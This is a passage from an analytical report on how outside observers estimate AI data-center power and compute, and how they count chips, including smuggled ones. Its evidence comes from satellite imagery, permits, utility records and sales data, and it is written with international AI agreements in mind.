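A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a real test of the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these features the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton," which is 4,396 watts of heat:

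144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. That is close for an estimate based on counting and measuring fans, but the agreement partly reflects the convention, which assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit as it passes through the tower. If the water cooled by twice as much, the same flow would carry twice the heat. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity can be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

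The Omaha case also shows that an accurate estimate of cooling capacity can leave IT power uncertain. A building that needs all 212 megawatts of cooling should have between about 175 and 212 megawatts of IT power, given a peak PUE of 1.2. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only about 79 megawatts per building and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed much more cooling than the computers need, or the researchers may have had other evidence about power. In either case, the match with the permit confirms that the researchers read the cooling towers correctly, but not their figure for IT power, which is the one that matters for AI.

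### From megawatts to chips

When a company has disclosed how many chips a site holds, the researchers can calculate its IT power directly:

IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power includes the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. It trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish the chip count. More often the researchers have to work backward from the power:

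Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last number is the speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that most leading training runs use. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, assuming the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, so the researchers halve its figure.

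A building with 100 megawatts of IT power can power about 57,500 chips if each chip uses 1,000 watts and the two overheads together multiply that by 1.74, the combined factor Epoch AI uses for chips not made by Nvidia. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the building has about 116,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that were twice as fast but used the same power would double that number, and the building would look the same from outside.

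The researchers therefore have to guess the type of chip from the owner and the date. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, allowing three months between the sale of a chip and its use. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its chip-ownership data, the estimates of which company owns which chips draw on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and company spending. Some of those estimates came from studying data centers, so Epoch AI uses only the parts that did not, to avoid circular reasoning.

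The table compares six sites, using figures from Epoch AI's entries and its November 2026 summary. The last column divides compute by power.

| Site and owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Omaha, Nebraska (Google) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
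| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (possibly ByteDance) | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei (Alibaba) | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

New Carlisle has the most power of any site that Epoch AI lists, but Abilene has a quarter more compute with a fifth less power. Horinger and Zhangbei have nearly equal power, but Horinger has about two and a half times the compute because of its chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* assumes that the site uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, while Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* assumes Huawei's Ascend 910C. If Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with chips like those at Horinger, the site would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000. Satellite images couldn't show which figure is right.

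Estimates of power are therefore better founded than estimates of compute. Analysts estimating power make assumptions about cooling machines, which manufacturers describe in public catalogs. They need a further assumption, about a company's purchases, to estimate compute.

### How far off are the estimates?

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true figure. At other sites, it compared the model's predictions with a different estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI reduced them by adjusting the model to fit the same reference data, so the errors at a new site could be larger.

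A further, more cautious analysis finds that an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times in five. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140. Since the record for a single site doubles every ten months, an error of 1.4 equals about five months of growth. Such estimates are good enough to rank the biggest sites roughly, but not to enforce a precise limit. If two governments agreed to cap a site at 100 megawatts and analysts estimated 130, the owner could plausibly answer that the true figure was 95.

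Mistaking one machine for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They could see that this was unrealistically high for a building of that size, and they later learned what the machines were. If the same mistake had produced 300 megawatts when the true figure was 150, they might not have noticed.

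Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to buildings with no obvious cooling fans outside, so it relies on other evidence for them. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but for now the gap in the model matters because Amazon is among the largest owners of AI data centers.

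The best protection against these errors is to estimate the same quantity in several ways. At Abilene the researchers had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Some came from direct reports and others from the cooling or chip models. The researchers chose 147 megawatts, near the bottom of the range, as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. At that level, eight buildings would need about 1.18 gigawatts, close to the 1.2 gigawatts that the developer, Crusoe, planned for the campus. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't an independent check because the evidence included company reports.

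Few sites offer this much evidence. American local governments often put permits online, but rules vary across the country and even more between countries. Where permits aren't published, analysts have to rely more on cooling equipment, and they lack the documents that would let them catch a mistake like the one at Fairwater.

### How much of the world's AI compute is covered?

Epoch AI reported that by late November 2026 its database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. On 6 November Epoch AI estimated that its sites held 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. The estimate a year earlier was 15 percent, according to 404 Media.

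The 45 percent doesn't measure how often analysts find what they look for, because the researchers haven't searched for much of the missing compute. They concentrate on the largest sites and mostly leave out any that opened before 2024. Smaller data centers, under 100 megawatts each, could also add up to a significant share. The estimate depends on a world total that comes from chip sales, so any error in that total carries over to the coverage.

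Coverage is also uneven between countries. In September 2026 the database had 86 sites, and Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a chart based on it, counted three in China. Globaïa attributes the small number to what open sources can verify and warns against treating it as a count of all the sites China has. The three Chinese sites in the table above have a total of 236,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Abilene's compute, but this isn't a measure of China's total compute.

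The shortage of Chinese sites is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to give Washington and Beijing the same facts. American analysts can examine American sites in detail, partly because companies must file permits with local governments, many of which post them online. Their knowledge of Chinese sites depends on what local governments and companies choose to release. At Horinger, they used a local government announcement that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. They allowed three more months for installing servers and estimated that the building would open in late December. The Chinese government could easily stop such announcements, but it would find the cooling towers much harder to hide.

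Even at covered sites, the record has gaps between observations. Globaïa connects the observations on its chart with straight lines, but points out that a pass in June and another in November don't show what happened in August.

### A builder's announcements in Ajman

Satellite images are more reliable when analysts use them to follow construction. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna Data Centers, announced it in October 2024 as the largest such facility in the region, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. The study compared Khazna's statements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

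| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It has broken ground | On 14 October, the site's outline and a strip of disturbed soil |
| October 2024 | The site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | On 22 August 2025, steel frames still going up |
| 21 April 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete | On 3 April, unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
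| April 2025 | The initial phase will finish in December 2026 | On 13 November 2025, much of the roof in place |

The images supported the first announcement and contradicted the one about the steel. The critical image was taken 18 days before the announcement, but images of 28 May and 10 June showed workers still laying what were probably concrete slabs over the foundation layer. Around August, the metal frames were only nearing completion and part of the foundation was still exposed. Khazna may, according to the study, have meant something else by "steel structures," but it could not have meant the frames that later images show going up.

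The original timetable was also implausible. Khazna promised to finish within 15 months, but most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. By April it had given a later date, which fits the images much better. The study suggests that companies may care more about marketing at the start of a project and become more realistic later.

Anyone can repeat the comparison for free, and a correct reading doesn't depend on the goodwill of Khazna or the Emirati government. But the comparison tests only the schedule. The images don't show whether the halls will use 5 megawatts each, and a builder could exaggerate the capacity without changing the buildings.

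### What Heim and Pilz doubted

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they said it is difficult to tell from pictures of buildings how many chips a data center has, what type they are and how much power it is using.

The Federation's study concedes that ordinary satellite cameras can't see indoors, but argues that images are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure, following construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Its conclusion moves closer to Heim and Pilz, recommending imagery for verifying construction rather than "for measuring compute or internal activities." Neither side claims that an image shows the chips, so they disagree mostly about how useful a rough estimate of capacity is.

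On power, the objection is weaker than it was in 2024, because Epoch AI has since shown that outsiders can estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, usually to within a factor of 1.4. But Heim and Pilz were writing about consumption, and capacity is only the most a site can use. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. One site could use a third more electricity than another with the same equipment, and fan smears in an occasional image wouldn't reveal the difference.

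Thermal images may eventually help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched on 30 March 2026, records heat with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing such images on working data centers. The federation also suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show the planned layout of the cabinet rows, which an analyst could use to estimate the number of cabinets. But analysts who examined the floor plan of North Korea's Kangson annex before the roof was on probably misjudged the building's use.

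The objection holds for the number and type of chips, because every estimate in the table above relies on company disclosures, sales figures or assumptions about what an owner would buy.

### Inside the building

The equipment outside a hall doesn't change when the owner replaces old chips with faster ones that use the same power. It also doesn't show how full the hall is, which an inspector could check by walking through it. For Huawei's buildings at Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the chip capacity by about 76 percent, the reported occupancy of cabinets across the surrounding development zone. If Huawei's own halls were full, the campus would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, and if they were half full, it would have about 53,000.

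Satellite images also cannot show who uses the chips. Google owns the chips at Omaha, but Epoch AI calls it "speculative" that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses them. AI developers rent compute from larger companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. The renter can be a competitor of the owner. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Enforcing a rule that limited how much compute one developer may use would require evidence about these contracts, because developers could share a campus or rent space on many.

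The hardest thing to see from a satellite is what the chips are being used for. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and they give off ordinary waste heat in every case. Nuclear analysts faced a similar problem with centrifuges, but inspectors at Natanz could at least take samples. A completed training run leaves nothing outside the building that inspectors could sample in the same way.

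## What do power use and chip shipments reveal?

An electricity meter would show how heavily the computers in a data center are being used, which no picture can. Utilities hold these readings and sometimes publish some of their data. Analysts can also track chips through customs records and the financial accounts of the companies that make and buy them.

### One cluster, several power figures

A data center's power in megawatts may refer to different things. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can each draw up to about 700 watts for long periods, or 70 megawatts for the chips alone. The rest of the computing equipment brings the total to about 1,472 watts per chip, according to Epoch AI, or 147 megawatts of IT power. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the whole facility can use 177 to 206 megawatts. At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, it would use between 106 and 165 megawatts.

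All of these figures describe the same machines, but the largest is nearly three times the smallest, so two governments could each quote a correct figure and still appear to disagree.

The power figure observers need depends on what a state has promised. If it has agreed to limit its compute, they need to know how much power a site could use, because the site can't exceed that without new equipment. If it has agreed to shut a site down, they need to know how much power the site is actually using, since the fans and transformers will look the same whether or not it is running.

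### Where observers find power figures

A utility knows how much electricity each customer uses but seldom publishes the figure. It is more likely to disclose how much it has agreed to supply, which is a maximum. A company's request for a grid connection can reveal its plans before it builds anything, though the company may request more power than it ends up using. The generators listed in an air permit also indicate a maximum.

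*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, considers how monitors could use utility records to find data centers. A data center's power demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less power at some hours than at others. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have high, steady demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and the largest reach 500 megawatts. Heavy, steady demand therefore narrows the search but does not show that a site does AI work. Monitors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government could forbid.

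If a company also generates its own electricity, the utility's records cover only part of what it uses, as happened in Memphis, Tennessee.

### Colossus

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since merged with SpaceX, opened the Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it held 100,000 H100-equivalents by early September of that year and 200,000 by mid-February 2025. At 1,472 watts each, 200,000 H100 chips would need about 294 megawatts of IT power, before cooling.

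The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was unusually open about xAI's power supply. In July 2024 it published a Google Earth image marking an existing 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one. xAI had requested another 150 megawatts, which the utility expected to supply that fall through a third substation.

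The Federation of American Scientists found the third substation in an image from 19 October 2025. It looked about the same size as the second, so the federation inferred a capacity of roughly 150 megawatts. The utility had announced that figure five months earlier, so the match is only a weak test of estimating capacity from images.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for the site. The federation considers this consistent with the 300 megawatts expected from the grid, but the range is wide enough to fit 220 or 480 as well. The two figures also measure different things, because the cooling equipment limits how much heat the buildings can remove, whatever the source of the electricity, while the utility's figure leaves out any power that xAI generated itself.

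In May 2025 the grid was supplying only about half the power that 200,000 chips could use, so either many of the chips were idle or xAI was generating a lot of its own power. Aerial photographs suggested that xAI was generating the power.

In 2024 xAI got permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs taken on 31 March 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, showed 35 at the site. The federation calls this a clear violation of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. The satellite image from October shows 12.

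The photographs had an effect because the permits limited the number of turbines, which can be counted in an image. Nobody needed to estimate megawatts or guess what the machines were for. But the complaints may not be the only reason xAI removed turbines, since it was also expecting another 150 megawatts from the grid that fall. xAI also ended the dispute with permanent permission for the number of turbines it could at first have had only temporarily. The October image shows how many turbines stood on the site that day, but not how many were running or whether xAI had moved the others elsewhere.

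### What heat can show

A satellite that records heat might have shown which turbines were running. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air, so a working stack should stand out from an idle one.

Power use is harder to estimate for the data halls, because a thermal sensor measures surface temperature, not the power used by the machines underneath. Colossus has both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, and the same 100 megawatts would produce lower surface temperatures at the towers, because evaporation cools them.

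A bank of chillers measuring 20 by 20 meters and 15 degrees warmer than the ground around it would fill 4 percent of one of Landsat's 100-meter pixels and raise the pixel's average temperature by 0.6 degrees. Sunlight on a dark parking lot could raise it by the same amount. The new HotSat-2 satellite has 3.5-meter pixels, and the same bank would fill about 33 of them, so an analyst could see whether the whole bank was warm or only part of it.

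The independent evidence so far comes mostly from nuclear sites such as Yongbyon, where signs of heat suggested that a known enrichment plant was running but did not show how many of its centrifuges were turning. A satellite company's claim to measure a data center's power use therefore needs to be tested against the operator's meters before anyone relies on it. The test must include days when the computers are running well below capacity, because telling full load from half load is the hard part.

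Power is an imperfect guide to compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year because newer chips do more computation per watt. Observers estimating a country's compute therefore need to count chips as well.

### Counting chips near the source

Many companies design AI chips, but few can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors quickly. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

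Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could use this concentration to track every new AI chip from the factory to the data center. A few inspectors at a few plants would see nearly the whole supply, while inspecting data centers would mean covering hundreds of buildings. But the count would be useful to rivals only if both trusted it. Beijing would have to rely on records from companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, and Washington on records from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips.

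No such system exists, so outsiders work from what companies disclose. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Its estimates combine the companies' revenue, average chip prices and reports of how many chips they shipped.

### From revenue to owners

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia regularly reports what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, but it doesn't break that share down by company. Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data center products made up about 88 percent of the total, so Microsoft accounted for a little over 21 percent of data center revenue.

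Microsoft's share of the chips was slightly higher than its share of spending, because large buyers pay less per chip. If large buyers make up half the market and get a 10 percent discount, they pay 90 percent of the full price, while the average price is 95 percent. Their share of the chips is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times their share of spending.

Company accounts provide a check on estimates of chip purchases. Meta relied mainly on Nvidia for its AI chips, and its capital spending grew quickly in 2025. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, as estimated for 2024, the share of its spending going to Nvidia would have fallen. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate to about 13 percent. The adjustment is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about Meta's spending.

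CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is easier to check because it published both its chip count and its power capacity. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. It added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts that year, or 1,472 watts per added chip. Epoch AI's data center model, which starts from the specifications of Nvidia's servers, predicts 1,454 watts.

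For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its power, which reached 850 megawatts, but not its chip count. Epoch AI inferred the mix of chips from Nvidia's sales and estimated that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents. Two rougher calculations came close. Applying the Abilene campus's ratio of compute to power in March 2026 to CoreWeave's power gives 734,000. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The calculations share several of Epoch AI's assumptions, so they are not fully independent, but a large mistake would probably have shown up in one of them.

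### Twenty million, less the known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how much of the world's AI compute has no known owner. They started with 20.2 million chips and subtracted the 15.7 million that Epoch AI had traced to named companies. That left about 4.5 million, of which Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to everyone else.

The paper's "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google held compute equal to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents.

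Epoch AI estimated that the five largest American owners held 71 percent of the 15.7 million total at the end of 2025.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, including chips not yet installed | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| China, without smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| All others | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

The first three rows add up to 15.7 million. The 3.36 million in the "all others" row aren't necessarily hidden. Tesla has said that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, and dozens of smaller cloud companies own many of the rest. Nvidia earned about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI," projects that governments promote to give their countries their own computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving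 perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is still more compute than xAI had.

The count can also include chips weeks or months before they run in a data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers.

### The count in late 2026

The figures for the end of 2025 went out of date quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* adds that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, about half that of all such chips Google had at the end of 2025. Broadcom also planned to start selling them to other companies, such as Anthropic, so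 analysts can no longer assume that they all belong to Google.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents arrived that year. As a rough projection, if deliveries in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, they would add about 34 million and bring the stock to some 54 million by the end of the year. If "all others" still held 17 percent of it, they would own about 9 million, which would leave more room to hide chips even though their share had not grown.

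Epoch AI now also estimates where chips are, using customs records and data on domestic production. By this method, published on 27 October 2026, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

China's share in the ownership data was just over 5 percent. This doesn't contradict the other figure, which concerns where the chips are, because the ownership data covers who bought them through official channels up to the end of 2025. Customs records may also pick up chips that reached China in violation of American rules, since smugglers have to get them past Chinese customs but have no particular reason to hide them there.

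Trade records suggest that chips are smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port without being counted as the country's exports, but a sixfold gap is large. As with nuclear equipment, the records show the type and value of the goods but not which chips they contain.

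### How many chips were smuggled?

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chips smuggled into China are still counted in the world total, because Nvidia's sales include them, but they are listed under the wrong owner, mostly among "all others."

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this:

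- American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) reports. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment gives a firm figure only for April and May 2025, which Epoch AI reports as $510 million and the foundation as $150 million.
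- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found about 86,000, according to Bloomberg's reporting. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 missing chips went there.

Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. Suppose that chips equivalent to 130,000 H100s from the known cases really reached China. The true total would be 520,000 if investigators had detected a quarter of all smuggling, 1.3 million if they had detected a tenth, and only about 160,000 if they had detected 80 percent. Epoch AI's middle assumption is a quarter, partly because studies of tax evasion suggest that rate, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often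 as tax evaders.

The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Sellers want customers, so reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year, the total would be 120,000. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to around 146,000. The main uncertainty is the volume per seller, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

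The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gives about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both methods use a few of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Two other groups have made public estimates. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, estimated the number for 2024 alone, using evidence such as a reported $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended that estimate through 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates.

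| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI counts 23 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more compute. The compute gap is larger mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell generation. It bases this assumption on the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times, which both described large Blackwell shipments. The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk began with the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

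Moving 660,000 H100-equivalents from "all others" to China would raise China's total at the end of 2025 from 1.12 million to 1.78 million, or from 5.5 to about 9 percent of the world's compute. Across Epoch AI's full interval, the share could be 7 to 13 percent. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. American rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI made its estimate.

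A better count would not settle whether anyone had broken a commitment. "Smuggled" here means shipped in violation of American export law, which China has never promised to obey, so a Chinese official could accept every number in the table and still deny that his country had done anything wrong.

### China's own chips

Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for China includes about 400,000 that Nvidia sold there legally. About 220,000 of these came from H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds 197,789 older A100 chips, equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. That count is misleadingly exact, since ChinaTalk says its estimates for these older chips are the least certain.

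The other 720,000 or so are mostly Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, counts far more Ascend chips, 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But an Ascend chip does less work than an H100. At a little over half an H100 each, SemiAnalysis's 1.3 million chips would equal Epoch AI's 720,000 H100-equivalents. Newer Ascend models won't necessarily be closer to the H100. Epoch AI assumes that a building due to open at Huawei's Horinger campus in 2028 will hold about 76,000 of the coming Ascend 950DT chips, which it counts as only 37,000 H100-equivalents.

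Forecasts of Huawei's output depend on which shortage they emphasize. SemiAnalysis stresses production at SMIC, where many of the large Ascend processors come out defective and small phone chips are more profitable to make. It also says SMIC could quickly shift more capacity to Ascend. Epoch AI puts more weight on the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, without which a finished processor is of little use. It expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

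The figure for 2028 is the product of two ratios. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it 99 times as much compute in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make, its output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues that Washington should keep its export controls, is even more pessimistic about Huawei, saying that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output.

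All these estimates show that China makes far less AI compute than Nvidia sells, and the gap is so wide that even large errors wouldn't close it. They are much less reliable as a measure of how much compute China has. Epoch AI counts only Huawei among Chinese designers, so it leaves out the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's separate data on large computing clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information about Chinese projects.

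## How small an AI facility can observers still find?

Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 attributes 3.36 million H100-equivalents to "all others," and outsiders know far less about the buildings that house them than about a campus like Abilene. Epoch AI measures data centers it already knows about, and finding unknown ones is a different task. With a site's coordinates, an analyst can order sharp images of a few square kilometers, look up permits and count fans, but an analyst searching for an unknown site doesn't know which buildings to photograph.

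If sharp images cost $8 per square kilometer, one complete set for China would cost about $77 million and would not show a hall built the following month. Planet's daily images cover the whole Earth, but a cooling tower fan 5.5 meters across spans only about two of their three-meter pixels. Governments have more and better images, but people or programs still have to examine them.

Maps can miss data centers too. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), researchers matched a list of addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. They warned that companies build data centers so quickly that some might not yet appear in the images or on the map.

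### A program that found every large site

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. It recognized every data center in his sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on these results for their estimate of how small a site satellites can find.

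A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. If a sample had 10 large sites, a program that misses a quarter of such sites on average would still find all 10 about one time in 18. If it had 30, a program that misses one in ten would find them all about one time in 24. The four failures are weak evidence too, because a program that recognizes half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. And since the sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, we can't tell from it where in that range the program starts to fail.

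Clymer could also test the program only on known data centers. A site that a government wanted to keep secret might look different. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure is based on this one analysis, and that observers might find smaller sites with more effort.

### What the cooling equipment gives away

Koopmanschap and Barten also make a physical argument that doesn't depend on Clymer's sample. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and ask what cooling equipment a site of each size would need. They then use a US government survey of commercial buildings to check whether ordinary buildings have the same equipment.

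| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary American buildings with similar equipment | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | Few | Yes, unless the owner hides it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43 percent of buildings above 18,500 square meters and 3 percent of the rest | Mostly |
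| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3 percent of buildings, including many large ones | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Similar air conditioners on 43 percent of buildings | No |

Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, a little over a quarter of a soccer field, so a row of tall towers beside it looks out of place. At one megawatt the owner would probably use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. At 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and nothing outside it looks unusual.

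The percentages alone don't support the dividing line between 10-megawatt and 1-megawatt facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a cooling tower as suspicious and a central chiller as unremarkable, but only 3 percent of smaller buildings have a cooling tower and only 3 percent of all commercial buildings have a central chiller. The size of the towers is a better argument for the line. At a 10-megawatt data center they stand on the ground in large arrays, while a tower at an ordinary building is usually a smaller unit on the roof.

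A detection limit in megawatts also corresponds to different amounts of compute in different countries. Ten megawatts of IT power supports about 12,400 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of compute to power, but about 4,800 at the ratio of Huawei's campus at Horinger. Satellites could therefore reveal a Chinese site with Huawei chips at less than half the compute of an American one. The amount of compute that fits below the limit also rises as chips improve. If compute per watt grows by a third each year, roughly OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025, a 10-megawatt site will hold about 2.4 times as much compute in three years.

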